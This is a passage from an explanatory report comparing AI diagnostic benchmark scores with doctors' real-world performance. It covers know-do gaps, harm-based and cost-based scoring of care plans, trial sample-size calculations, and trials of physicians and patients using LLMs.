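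The gap was reversed in American clinics. In *Measuring the Quality of Physician Practice by Using Clinical Vignettes*, Peabody, Luck and colleagues (2004) studied 116 primary care physicians at two veterans' hospitals and two private medical centres. The physicians saw actors trained to portray patients with common illnesses such as diabetes and depression, completed vignettes of the same illnesses, or did both. Reviewers scored each physician against a list of things a good doctor should do, and also scored the notes the physicians wrote after seeing the actors.

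| How the researchers measured care | Average score |
|---|---|
| Actors' reports of the visit | 73% |
| Vignettes | 68% |
| Medical records | 63% |

The physicians did 5 points better with the actors than on paper. An earlier study by the same group, *Comparison of Vignettes, Standardized Patients, and Chart Abstraction* (2000), found the same order of scores with 20 physicians at two clinics. Scores from the records were lowest because doctors don't write down everything they do, so any study that judges doctors by their notes calls for caution.

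Studies in India found large gaps between what doctors knew and what they did. In *Money for Nothing* (2007), Das and Hammer tested doctors in Delhi on vignettes and sent observers to watch the same doctors at work about a month later. The doctors did much less than they had shown they knew how to do. Private doctors, who earned a fee from each patient, came closer to their own vignette performance than public doctors on fixed salaries did to theirs. Doctors who knew more also did more, so the vignettes were still of some use for telling good doctors from bad ones.

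*The Know-Do Gap in Quality of Health Care for Childhood Diarrhea and Pneumonia in Rural India* (Mohanan, Vera-Hernández and colleagues, 2015) used vignettes to test 340 practitioners in rural Bihar, many of whom had no medical qualification. Actors posing as the parents of a sick child also visited practices in the sample. On the diarrhoea vignette, 3.5 per cent of practitioners offered oral rehydration salts, the correct treatment, which is cheap and widely available. None offered them to the actors. On the same vignette, 20.9 per cent chose potentially harmful treatments, such as unneeded antibiotics, while 71.9 per cent gave them to the actors. The vignettes therefore overstated the quality of care these practitioners gave, even though their vignette results were already poor.

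The widest gap between vignettes and practice was in tuberculosis care. In *Use of Standardised Patients to Assess Quality of Tuberculosis Care* (2015), Das, Kwan and colleagues sent actors with typical symptoms to private practitioners in Delhi, who managed only 52 of 250 visits correctly. Sixty-nine of the practitioners also completed a vignette. Fifty of them (73 per cent) ordered a chest X-ray or a sputum test in the vignette, but only seven (10 per cent) did so when an actor visited.

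The practitioners knew which test to order, so ignorance can't explain a gap like that. *Quality and Accountability in Health Care Delivery* (Das, Holla and colleagues, 2016) found evidence that effort matters. It followed doctors in rural India who worked in both a public clinic and their own private practice. The same doctors gave actors better care in their private practices, on every measure the researchers used.

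These results don't transfer directly to the doctors in the AI studies, most of whom are fully qualified and practise in rich countries. The American physicians had volunteered and knew that an actor might visit, which may have made them more careful. But the Delhi practitioners had also agreed to the visits, and they still showed a gap.

### Putting the two errors together

Unfair test conditions and the know-do gap pull the overstatement in opposite directions. Let *H* stand for the handicap, meaning the points that doctors lose because of test conditions they wouldn't face in practice. Let *K* stand for the know-do gap, meaning their score on a fair test minus their score with patients. The doctors' fall from test to practice is then *K* − *H*, and the overstatement, which is the AI's fall minus the doctors' fall, becomes

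Overstatement = AI's fall + *H* − *K*

A benchmark understates the AI's advantage only if the know-do gap is larger than the handicap and the AI's own fall combined.

For American doctors, the published figures point to overstatement. On Microsoft's NEJM cases, the ban on references alone gives a handicap of up to 14 points. If we take *K* from the 2004 study by Peabody and colleagues, it is −5. Even if the AI did exactly as well in practice as on the test, the overstatement would be

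0 + 14 − (−5) = 19 points

That would leave the AI about 42 points ahead of doctors without references, rather than 61. The lead would shrink further if the AI's score fell or if the doctors could consult colleagues or specialists. The calculation is crude because Peabody and colleagues scored routine care of common illnesses, while Microsoft scored diagnosis of rare ones.

In Delhi, the same formula gives the opposite result. An AI that matched the practitioners on the tuberculosis vignette, ordering the right test 73 per cent of the time, would have a benchmark gap of zero. If it did as well with real patients, it would be 63 points ahead of the practitioners, who ordered the test 10 per cent of the time. If it instead lost about 36 points, the most that any model lost when Ravenda and colleagues made it interview the patient, it would still be about 27 points ahead. This assumes that patients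 would get the tests the AI ordered, which is a lot to assume in a clinic where someone has to arrange and pay for the X-ray.

The know-do gap is much harder to measure for the diseases in the NEJM case records, because an actor can pretend to have a cough or a sick child at home but can't fake Langerhans-cell histiocytosis of the lung, which shows up on a scan.

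## Diagnosis scores, treatment choices and patient outcomes

Many of the tests in which AI far outscores doctors stop at the diagnosis. A correct diagnosis helps a patient only if somebody acts on it, the disease is treatable, and treatment starts in time. Not every patient meets these conditions, so even a large lead in diagnosis can produce only a small difference in patient outcomes.

### From a diagnosis to an outcome

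Suppose 1,000 patients visit a clinic. Doctors diagnose 600 of them correctly, and an AI correctly diagnoses the same 600 and another 200, a lead of 20 percentage points. The table uses invented percentages to show what happens to those 200 patients.

| Step | Share who get this far | Patients left |
|---|---|---|
| The AI names a disease that the doctors missed | | 200 |
| The diagnosis changes the treatment | 40% | 80 |
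| An effective treatment exists | 50% | 40 |
| The patient gets it in time | 50% | 20 |
| It prevents a treatment failure | 25% | 5 |

Suppose also that treatment fails for 20 of the 1,000 patients under the doctors' care, meaning that they get worse or don't recover. With the AI's diagnoses it would fail for 15, so the failure rate would drop by half a percentage point, from 2.0 to 1.5 per cent. Preventing a quarter of all failures would be a good result for a clinic, but using the AI's 20-point lead to measure the improvement in patients' health would overstate it by a factor of 40.

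A more accurate diagnosis doesn't always change a patient's treatment, because different diseases often get the same one. In NEJM case 36-2021, GPT-4 missed *Erysipelothrix* and listed mainly skin infections that are more common. Penicillin cures *Erysipelothrix* and many of those infections, so a doctor who followed GPT-4's list might have cured the patient anyway. The correct diagnosis would matter more if the doctor had chosen vancomycin, a common hospital antibiotic that *Erysipelothrix* resists. Patients can also miss out on the right care because clinicians don't act on what they know. Most of the Delhi practitioners who ordered the right tuberculosis test in a vignette didn't order it for an actor with the same symptoms.

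The percentages depend on which conditions the AI catches and the doctors miss. Most of the 200 patients could benefit if they are having heart attacks, but almost none could if they have rare conditions with no treatment. Two AI systems with the same 20-point lead could therefore help very different numbers of patients.

### Why a good list can go with a poor plan

Andrew Parsons of the University of Virginia, who studies how doctors make treatment decisions, explains in The Conversation's *AI is now very good at diagnosing health problems* (2026) why diagnosis is easier for LLMs than choosing a treatment. An experienced doctor compares the patient with a remembered picture of each disease, including who tends to get it and how it progresses. An LLM can do something similar with text because, in medical writing, the word "pneumonia" reliably follows mentions of fever and a cloudy patch on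 a chest X-ray. Choosing a treatment means setting priorities, and patterns in text help less with that.

A simple decision rule shows how the two skills can come apart. Treating a suspected disease helps a patient who has it and harms one who doesn't, so treatment is worthwhile when

probability × benefit > (1 − probability) × harm

which rearranges to

probability > harm ÷ (harm + benefit)

Suppose two diseases each have a 5 per cent probability. Treating the first gains 9 units of health if the patient has it and loses 1 unit if not, so treatment is worthwhile only above a probability of 1 ÷ 10, or 10 per cent, and the doctor should not treat it. Treating the second gains 49 units or loses 1, so the threshold is 2 per cent and the doctor should treat it. Either disease might be fourth on a list of possible diagnoses, and a test of top-10 accuracy would give the same credit for both. An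 AI could therefore rank every disease correctly and still treat the wrong one. The harm of treatment also depends on the patient's age, other illnesses and wishes, which can change the right plan without changing the list.

Covering every possibility earns points on a diagnosis list, where the test-taker isn't penalized for adding a tenth diagnosis. The same habit can make a management plan worse, because a tenth test or drug costs the patient money and sometimes causes harm.

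Treatment plans are also harder to mark than diagnoses. Researchers writing for Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania, asked six LLMs four difficult questions about caring for hospital patients, five times each. The models disagreed significantly, and the researchers note that many such decisions have no single correct answer. Swan (2026) reports a similar limit in *AI chatbots can identify unnecessary medical tests*. The chatbots in that study could recognise tests that patients didn't need, but did worse where medical experts disagreed.

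### Scoring plans by the harm they could do

The April 2026 *Science* study scored treatment decisions by counting how many items in each answer appeared on an expert scoring sheet. *First, do NOHARM* instead assesses what could happen to a patient if someone followed the plan. Its 100 core cases come from real electronic consultations at Stanford, in which a primary care doctor writes to a specialist for advice. The researchers altered some details to protect patients' privacy.

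Three physicians rated each possible action in a case from 1 to 9. A plan makes an error if it leaves out an action rated 7 or higher, or includes one rated 3 or lower. The error counts as severe only if all three physicians gave the action the most extreme rating.

In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction to an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab. She wants to continue treatment, and her next dose is due in two weeks. The diagnosis is known, so the only question is what to do. GPT-5.5 recommended cancelling the dose, speaking to her oncologist and referring her urgently to an allergist. Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended giving the dose more slowly, with drugs to reduce the reaction.

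Advice from 24 AI systems could have led to severe harm in 2.9 to 24.6 per cent of cases, depending on the system, compared with 37 per cent for doing nothing. More than 80 per cent of the severe errors were omissions. AI tools that search medical references before answering did better than general-purpose models.

The researchers also tested 101 American generalist physicians on six cases each, two with ordinary references, two with GPT-5.4, and two with any tools they liked. Physicians scored higher with GPT-5.4 than with references alone, but still lower than many of the AI systems alone. This supports the view that AI's lead is real, because the lead appears on a measure of harm as well as on lists of diagnoses. The physicians were also a fair comparison group, since generalists had originally sent these questions to specialists.

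The marking probably exaggerates the lead, however. The automatic grader often counted an action as missing if the answer implied it without stating it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor may consider too obvious to write down, even though the instructions asked for complete plans. The physicians who rated the actions were also told to ignore cost. Actions rated in the middle of the scale, including many wasteful ones, received little weight, so a long plan full of unnecessary tests would lose few points. Penalizing length barely changed the ranking of the models. The researchers warn that the scores are not rates of harm in real clinics.

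Evidence from real patients shows a smaller lead. Medical Economics' *Are you smarter than an AI algorithm?* (2025) reports a study of virtual urgent care in which 77 per cent of the AI's recommendations were optimal, compared with 67 per cent of the physicians'. Fewer of the AI's recommendations were potentially harmful. The physicians worked in a service that already used the AI, which may have raised their scores. When Google tried its AI system AMIE with real patients, reviewers rated the doctors' plans as more practical.

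Ratings also depend on who gives them. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) had health workers at two Nigerian clinics write a care plan for each patient, which they could revise after feedback from an LLM. Academic physicians who later read the notes preferred the revised plans. Physicians at the clinics, who saw the same patients and didn't know which plan was which, found little or no improvement. A reviewer who has only the notes can reward a plan for being thorough, while a doctor who has seen the patient can tell whether the extra items were needed.

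### What it would cost to follow the AI's advice

A study in *NEJM AI*, led by Dvir Aran of the Technion in Israel, measured cost, which NOHARM leaves out. Aran's team gave 24 AI systems the notes from 200 real outpatient and emergency visits and asked each system for a care plan. They priced the tests and referrals in these plans and in the treating physicians' plans at 2026 Medicare rates. According to Stanford Health Policy's *Comparative Cost of Care Recommended by LLMs vs. Treating Physicians* (2026), the AI plans cost an average of $314 per visit, 3.2 times the $97 average for the physicians' plans. The AI systems also recommended nearly twice as many new medicines as the physicians.

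TechTarget's *AI's recommendations cost 3x more than physician care plans* (2026) breaks down the costs for the 20 general-purpose models. Tests cost $176 per visit in the AI plans and $71 in the physicians', accounting for $105 of the $217 difference in cost per visit. Extra specialist referrals account for most of the rest. Physicians ordered no tests in 66.5 per cent of visits, and the AI systems added tests in 45 to 79 per cent of those, often standard blood panels. Even the cheapest system's plans averaged $209. Telling the models to watch costs, or to be extremely unwilling to spend money, narrowed the gap but did not close it.

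Some of the extra care may have been worthwhile, since nearly a fifth of the AI plans followed clinical guidelines and included something the physician had left out. The study compares costs, and a cheaper plan isn't always better. Doctors also don't write down everything they do, so their documented plans may understate what they ordered. But a physician who has examined a patient can rule out diseases that the notes leave open, and would have the same advantage in practice. Aran wants developers to build systems "that know what is enough".

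Microsoft found the opposite on its benchmark, where MAI-DxO with a limited budget spent about 19 per cent less per case than the doctors did. The findings can both be true because every patient in Microsoft's benchmark had a serious disease to find, whereas in two-thirds of Aran's visits the physician thought no tests were needed. MAI-DxO also includes a simulated doctor that objects to expensive tests, and the o3 model alone spent more than three times as much as MAI-DxO. Overspending is therefore partly a default that developers can change, though Aran's results suggest that a line in the prompt isn't enough.

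*Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models* (2026) compared how doctors and LLMs prioritised preventive services for two patients by estimating the life-years their choices would gain. With the prompt that made the models most selective, the median LLM result was slightly better than the doctors' for long visits (by 0.08 for one patient and 0.24 for the other). It was slightly worse for short visits (by 0.23 and 0.04), where choosing what to leave out matters most, although Gemini 2 still beat the doctors for one of the patients.

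### Triage, tone and gender

*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether LLMs recommend care that patients don't need. It used 6,232 scenarios built from Reddit posts, messages from cancer patients, and written cases and exam questions. For each scenario, five LLMs answered three yes-or-no questions: whether the patient could manage at home, should see a clinician in person, or needed a test, referral or other medical resource. Ten physicians answered the same questions for some of the scenarios. The reference standard was the majority answer of three physicians who read the original version of the scenario.

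Most of the LLMs recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did. The researchers then had GPT-4o rewrite cases by swapping or removing the patient's gender, or by making the patient sound more dramatic or less certain. In one post, it changed "My arms sometimes hurt when I sneeze" to "My arms really sometimes hurt when I sneeze". Unnecessary recommendations often became more common after these changes.

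| Who answered | Accuracy on original cases | Points lost when gender changed | Change on cases where the physicians' majority answer stayed the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 90.5% | 2.2 | +0.8 |
| GPT-4o | 91.7% | 3.4 | −3.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 89.9% | 10.4 | −13.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 89.7% | 2.2 | −3.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 78.1% | 15.0 | −14.2 |
| MedGemma-27B | 74.2% | 3.3 | −1.3 |

The last column makes the physicians look steadier than they are, because it includes only the cases on which their majority answer didn't change. The gender column is a fairer comparison. There, Llama lost no more than the physicians did, while Qwen and DeepSeek lost far more, so sensitivity to wording varies a great deal between models. GPT-4o lost 10 points when patients sounded more dramatic, but the physicians also lost 6 to 8 points on each question. Part of both falls may reflect harder cases,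 because the researchers changed the tone only of the Reddit posts and cancer messages.

The physicians' scores also show how often they disagreed. When three physicians split two to one, one of the three answers counts as wrong, so their error rate is a third of the rate at which they split. They were wrong 14.6 per cent of the time on whether a patient could manage at home, so they must have split on about 44 per cent of those cases. Care counted as "unnecessary" in this benchmark is therefore sometimes care that one physician in three would have recommended.

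The five models are also old, and newer ones may behave differently. But NOHARM found that every model did worse when researchers changed details that shouldn't affect the advice, and the 24 AI systems in Aran's study also recommended more care than the physicians did. A test made up of NEJM case records can't reveal a tendency to recommend too much care, because every patient in it is ill. That tendency would matter much more in a clinic where most patients need little or no treatment. AI can also make the opposite error, and ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of about half the emergencies in its triage test.

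### How many patients an outcome trial needs

The fall in treatment failure in the invented clinic, from 2.0 to 1.5 per cent, would be hard to detect. Suppose that a trial randomly assigns patients to care with or without the AI and compares the failure rates of the two groups, which researchers call arms. The number of patients it needs in each arm is

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

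Here p₁ and p₂ are the failure rates without and with the AI. The value of z₁ is 1.96, which limits the chance of finding a difference that isn't there to 5 per cent. The value of z₂ is 0.84, which gives the trial 80 per cent power, meaning an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The calculation takes four steps:

1. (1.96 + 0.84)² ≈ 7.85, using unrounded values of z.
2. 0.02 × 0.98 + 0.015 × 0.985 ≈ 0.0344
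3. (0.02 − 0.015)² = 0.000025
4. 7.85 × 0.0344 ÷ 0.000025 ≈ 10,800

The trial needs about 10,800 patients per arm to detect a difference between roughly 216 failures in one arm and 162 in the other. By the same formula, a trial could detect the 20-point lead in diagnosis (80 against 60 per cent) with 79 patients per arm. This helps to explain why researchers have published so many comparisons of diagnosis and so few of outcomes.

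Real trials usually need more patients than the formula gives. A doctor who uses the AI for some patients may apply what it taught them to the others, so researchers often randomise doctors or whole clinics instead of patients. Patients of the same doctor tend to have similar outcomes, so each one adds less information. To allow for this clustering, researchers multiply the sample size by

1 + (m − 1) × ICC

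where m is the number of patients per doctor and ICC, the intracluster correlation, is the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between doctors. With 100 patients per doctor and an ICC of only 0.01, the multiplier is 1.99, and the trial needs about 21,500 patients per arm.

Researchers can reduce these numbers by enrolling patients at higher risk. If treatment failed for 20 per cent of them and the AI reduced that to 15 per cent, also a cut of a quarter, about 900 patients per arm would be enough before allowing for clustering. The result would apply only to high-risk patients, which brings back the problem of case mix. Researchers can also measure something that changes in most patients, such as blood pressure or blood sugar, but a better reading is only an indirect sign that patients will live longer or feel better.

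Patient outcomes are the right thing to measure, because an AI could improve diagnoses and paperwork for years without making anyone healthier. But a trial that finds no difference in a rare outcome may have been too small to detect one. The Kenyan trial that Ranji cites also had to detect a change in a rare event. With 2,000 patients per arm, a trial would have less than a one-in-four chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 2.0 to 1.5 per cent. If the rate were 2.0 per cent in both arms, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference would extend about 0.9 percentage points either side of zero, so the AI could have reduced or increased failures by almost half.

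Supporters of AI can't use this argument to dismiss every disappointing trial. If a trial with 10,800 patients per arm found the same failure rate in both, the interval for the difference would extend about 0.4 points either side of zero, ignoring clustering. That would rule out the half-point gain. Even that trial could miss benefits that appear after follow-up ends. With two weeks of follow-up, it would record no gain for someone whose cancer the AI had found two years early.

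## What happens when a doctor or patient uses the AI

When researchers test an LLM alone, they paste in the whole case, often with a prompt they have refined over several attempts, and grade the answer. A doctor or patient who uses the same LLM has to type in the facts that matter, find the useful part of the reply, and decide whether to believe it. A mistake at any of these steps can leave them with a wrong answer on a case the LLM would have gotten right when tested alone.

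One way to measure the loss is to work out how much of the AI's lead reaches the person using it:

Share of the lead passed on = (person with AI − person without AI) ÷ (AI alone − person without AI)

If doctors score 60 without the AI, the AI scores 80 alone, and doctors score 70 with it, they have gained half of its 20-point lead. If they gained only a tenth of that lead, their work would improve by 2 points, even if the benchmark was fair.

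### Fifty physicians with GPT-4

In a trial published by Goh and colleagues in 2024, the median score was 76 per cent for doctors with GPT-4, 74 for doctors without it and 92 for GPT-4 alone. Doctors with GPT-4 therefore scored 2 points higher than those without it, about a ninth of GPT-4's 18-point lead. The trial took place in late 2023 and the model is long out of date, but people still cite it as proof that access to AI doesn't help doctors.

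With 50 physicians, the trial was too small to prove that. The 95 per cent interval for the benefit of giving physicians GPT-4 ran from −4 to 8 points, so the true share could have been nearly half or below zero. GPT-4's score on its own came from three runs through six cases, and the interval for its lead over the physicians without it ran from 2 to 30 points. The marking also gave points for writing out the findings for and against each diagnosis, which takes an LLM seconds but is tedious for a doctor with an hour to do up to six cases. On the final diagnosis, physicians with GPT-4 had 1.9 times the odds of being at least partly right, which suggests a benefit but doesn't establish one, because the interval ran from 0.9 to 4.0.

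All 22 physicians whose transcripts survived had used the chatbot, so lack of use doesn't explain the result. Goh and colleagues suggested that prompting might explain it. They had revised their own prompt repeatedly before testing GPT-4 alone, while 14 of the 50 physicians had used ChatGPT once or never. Physicians who used ChatGPT at least monthly gained 5 points from access and the others gained nothing, but the confidence intervals were too wide to show that the two groups differed.

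Goh and colleagues also ran a trial on treatment decisions, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, with 92 physicians and five cases. This time GPT-4 did help. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* (2026), a review of such studies, reports a gain of 6.5 points (interval 2.7 to 10.2) and about two more minutes spent on each case by physicians with GPT-4. The extra time may explain some of the gain. Scoring sheets for treatment decisions also tend to reward answers that list more items, as Allen Li argued about the *Science* study, and an LLM can readily supply more.

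### Members of the public

Patients using an LLM fell much further short of the LLM's performance alone than Goh's physicians did. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 adults in the UK descriptions of common medical problems, written as if the reader were the patient. Participants had to choose a level of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they were considering. Three groups used an LLM (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they would use at home, mostly search engines and trusted websites such as the NHS's.

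| Task | LLMs alone | People using the LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Naming a relevant condition | 94.9% | Under 34.5% |
| Choosing the right level of care | 56.3% | Under 44.2% |

The control group chose the right level of care about as often as the LLM users, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. This implies that up to about 48 per cent of the control group named one. For that task, the share of the LLM's lead that carried over to its users was therefore negative.

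In the transcripts, the LLMs mentioned a relevant condition in 66 to 73 per cent of conversations, depending on the model. So roughly 26 of the 60 points were lost before the user had a right answer to read, partly because the LLMs lacked information. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations and found that users began 16 of them with only part of the necessary information, and added more symptoms later in only seven of those. The other 34 points or so were lost when users wrote their answers. The LLMs suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34 per cent were right. Users wrote down an average of 1.33, of which 38.7 per cent were right, so they did only slightly better than if they had picked at random from the LLM's suggestions.

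Some of the errors came from the AI. Two people sent very similar descriptions of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

The fall from 95 to 34 per cent somewhat exaggerates the harm. An answer counted as right if any condition in it was on the doctors' list, so people who listed fewer conditions had fewer chances to be right. Patients also need the right care more than they need to name their illness, and accuracy in choosing care fell by about 12 points, from a score that was already poor when the AI worked alone. The participants were paid £2.25 to imagine their symptoms. A real patient would be more anxious, but would also have more reason to keep asking, and could answer questions that a written scenario doesn't cover.

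The models date from 2024, and Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether better models would help users more or only widen the gap between the models' scores on their own and users' scores with their help. A newer model that asked better questions could recover some of the missing facts, but GPT-6 Astra's incomplete questioning in *PersonaChatBench* suggests that the problem remains.

Bean and colleagues also checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted their results. On 236 exam questions about the same conditions, they found that a model could score above 80 per cent while its users scored below 20. They then replaced the human participants with LLMs playing patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7 per cent of the time, far more often than people did, and their scores on a given scenario were unrelated to people's scores on it. Most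 of the recent interview tests also use simulated patients, so they may miss part of the drop in accuracy that occurs with real ones.

### Believing a wrong answer

An AI can also lead doctors to make a mistake that they wouldn't have made alone. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), physicians treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease, Lyndsay syndrome. An AI had supposedly labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. The physicians decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were wrong, because the drug had the same effect in both groups.

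| | Experiment 1: drug works | Experiment 2: drug is useless |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 105 | 118 |
| Recovery with the drug / without it | 70% / 20% | 70% / 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients given the drug | 89% | 78% |
| "Low sensitivity" patients given the drug | 56% | 37% |
| Effectiveness rating, "highly sensitive" (0–100) | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Effectiveness rating, "low sensitivity" (0–100) | 51 | 47.2 |
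| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the wrong label would have cost patients their health. Physicians gave the drug to 34 per cent fewer of the "low sensitivity" patients, in percentage points, and it raised the chance of recovery by 50 points, so the label reduced recoveries by

0.34 × 0.50 ≈ 0.17

or about five patients in every 30. In the second experiment, the physicians concluded that a useless drug worked, and that it worked better for the patients the AI had picked out.

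The physicians knew nothing about the disease, so it made sense to rely on the label at first, but it is worrying that 60 patients' results didn't change their minds. It is less clear whether AI had much to do with this, because neither experiment included a group of physicians who saw no labels or a group who saw labels from a human expert. Vinas and colleagues had earlier run the same task with members of the public without describing the labels as an AI's, and the results were similar, so any official-looking classification might have the same effect. The physicians were also online volunteers who reported their own profession, and doctors in practice would have a patient's history to compare with the label.

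Training physicians to use AI doesn't seem to stop wrong advice from misleading them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 that compared AI-trained physicians who received LLM advice containing errors with others who received error-free advice. Sánchez (2026) reports in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, that the wrong advice still misled the physicians.

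### What training and better design have achieved

Goh and colleagues argued that teaching doctors to write prompts, or building ready-made prompts into their software, could reduce the losses. Sánchez still counts Goh's 2024 trial as the only randomised one on open-ended diagnosis, but other researchers have since run several more, with better results.

The largest gain came from a trial led by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi at LUMS, a university in Pakistan, and reported in the preprint *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*. Fifty-eight physicians, all of whom had first taken a course on AI, worked on written cases. Those with GPT-4o scored 71 per cent on average, compared with 43 per cent for those with only conventional resources. The trial shows that access to an LLM helps trained physicians, but not that the training made the difference, because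 nobody used the LLM without it. The control group also scored about 30 points below the American physicians in Goh's trial, which left much more room for improvement. *Impact of LLM Assistance on Physician Decision-Making*, a trial with 249 physicians in Indonesia, Kenya and the Netherlands, also found that access to GPT-4o improved performance on vignettes.

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) is the best test of how the AI's design affects results, because it reused Goh's six cases and scoring. The trial gave GPT-4 standing instructions to assess each case itself, compare its assessment with the physician's, point out disagreements and criticise both. Of the seventy physicians who used this version, some saw the LLM's assessment before forming their own and averaged 85 per cent, while others wrote down their answers first and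 averaged 82 per cent. Physicians using conventional resources averaged 75 per cent.

*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer model, GPT-5, on difficult kidney cases. The 97 clinicians, mostly kidney specialists, could list up to three diagnoses. Those in the AI group answered, saw a suggestion GPT-5 had written in advance, and could then revise their answer.

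| Trial | Without AI | With AI | AI alone | Share of the lead passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% | 11% |
| Everett and colleagues, physician first | 75% | 82% | 87% | 58% |
| Everett and colleagues, GPT-4 first | 75% | 85% | 87% | 83% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues, GPT-5 | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% | 51% |

The shares are rough, partly because Goh's scores are medians and Everett's are averages. Using the median for Everett's AI, 89.5 per cent, lowers the shares to 48 and 69 per cent. All are still far above a ninth, which supports the view that much of the loss in Goh's trial was avoidable.

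The new workflow may not explain all of the improvement, however. Everett and colleagues had no separate control group. According to their preprint, the 75 per cent figure is the score of the physicians who answered before consulting the LLM. The same physicians then got a second look at each case, which might have helped a little even without AI. Also, 39 per cent of the physicians in this trial used generative AI every week, compared with 16 per cent in Goh's.

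Having the physician answer before consulting the LLM should preserve an independent opinion, but the LLM then tended to repeat the physician's ideas, even though it was instructed to analyse the case independently. In a sample of cases, its list contained all three of a physician's diagnoses 48 per cent of the time when it had been given them and 3 per cent when it hadn't, so its agreement with the physician is weaker evidence than it seems. After consulting the LLM, physicians who had answered first improved their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and got worse in 12.

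In the kidney trial, the clinicians' main mistake was to ignore good advice. When they were wrong and GPT-5 was right, they switched to a correct answer in 85 of 178 cases and didn't in the other 93. This fits the claim by Emanuel and his co-authors that doctors often override a machine that is right. Only one of 69 answers that were right at first became wrong after the clinician saw a wrong suggestion. But the 69 seem to include cases where GPT-5 was also right, so they don't show how often wrong advice misleads clinicians.

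Before seeing any suggestion, the clinicians in the AI group were right 25.4 per cent of the time, about 12 points less than the group without AI. They may have put less effort into a first answer because they knew help was coming. The 32-point improvement within the AI group may therefore overstate the benefit, and the 20-point difference between the groups is a fairer measure.

Neither trial tested whether clinicians can give an LLM the right facts. Everett's physicians copied and pasted the whole vignette after a live demonstration, and Bentegeac's clinicians didn't have to enter anything. In practice, clinicians have no ready-made vignette to paste. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) describes a tool in Nairobi clinics that reduces typing by reading the clinician's notes, but such software can only use what the clinician has asked about and recorded, and clinicians still have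 to act on its alerts. We can learn little from these trials about members of the public, who lost the most, because people without medical training are much less able to judge which of two suggestions is right.

### Whether explanations help

If doctors ignore the AI's right answers and accept its wrong ones, an obvious remedy is to have it explain its reasoning so they can check it. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 101 American radiologists. Each diagnosed 20 cases from a short description and at least one scan, either with no help or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4.

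| Advice from GPT-4 | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | How often they followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a short reason | 65% for the first, 80% for all five | 2.5 points (not significant) | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis, with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

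Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians find and correct the model's errors. It clearly did better than the list of five, because radiologists given the list usually followed its first entry even when it was wrong. But radiologists who saw the reasoning accepted wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw a bare answer. Their 7-point advantage over the bare-answer group may come partly from better advice, because GPT-4 got one more of the 20 cases right when it reasoned step by step. The advantage remained when the researchers adjusted for whether the advice was correct. It was no longer significant when they kept only the cases in which GPT-4 was consistently right or consistently wrong, although that also removed many cases where the advice could have made a difference.

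*When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a less encouraging result from 257 medical students in China. The students chose medicines for written cases, with advice from GPT-4o that was right 73 per cent of the time. Adding an explanation raised their accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when it was wrong. GPT-4o's explanations were equally fluent in both cases, and the students took fluency as a sign of accuracy. Showing probabilities, such as 70 per cent for one drug and 30 per cent for another, increased the harm from wrong explanations.

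On average, the explanations still helped:

0.73 × 6.3 − 0.27 × 4.9 ≈ 3.3 points

If the two effects stayed the same size, explanations would help on balance whenever the AI was right more than 44 per cent of the time (4.9 ÷ 11.2), a rate current models easily exceed on most written tests. But the average counts all mistakes equally, and one persuasive argument for a dangerous drug could outweigh several small improvements.

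The radiologists averaged 13.6 years of medical experience, so they may have been better than students at checking an argument. Khanna and colleagues didn't test experienced doctors, but greater competence didn't protect their students from wrong explanations. The more competent students who were suitably unsure of themselves lost the most, 12.4 points.

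## Results from working clinics

Kenya has the fullest evidence on whether LLMs' lead over doctors on written cases carries over to patients. Researchers there have compared LLMs with doctors on local vignettes, studied the rollout of an LLM at a chain of clinics, and run a randomised trial at the same chain. The LLMs answered the vignettes only after the trial had stopped enrolling, so their scores didn't predict the trial's result, but they show what a benchmark would have led people to expect.

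The LLMs worked alone on the vignettes, but in the clinics an LLM only advised the clinicians. The clinic studies therefore measure how much the AI helped clinicians, not the performance gap between AI and clinicians in real practice.

### The Kenyan vignettes

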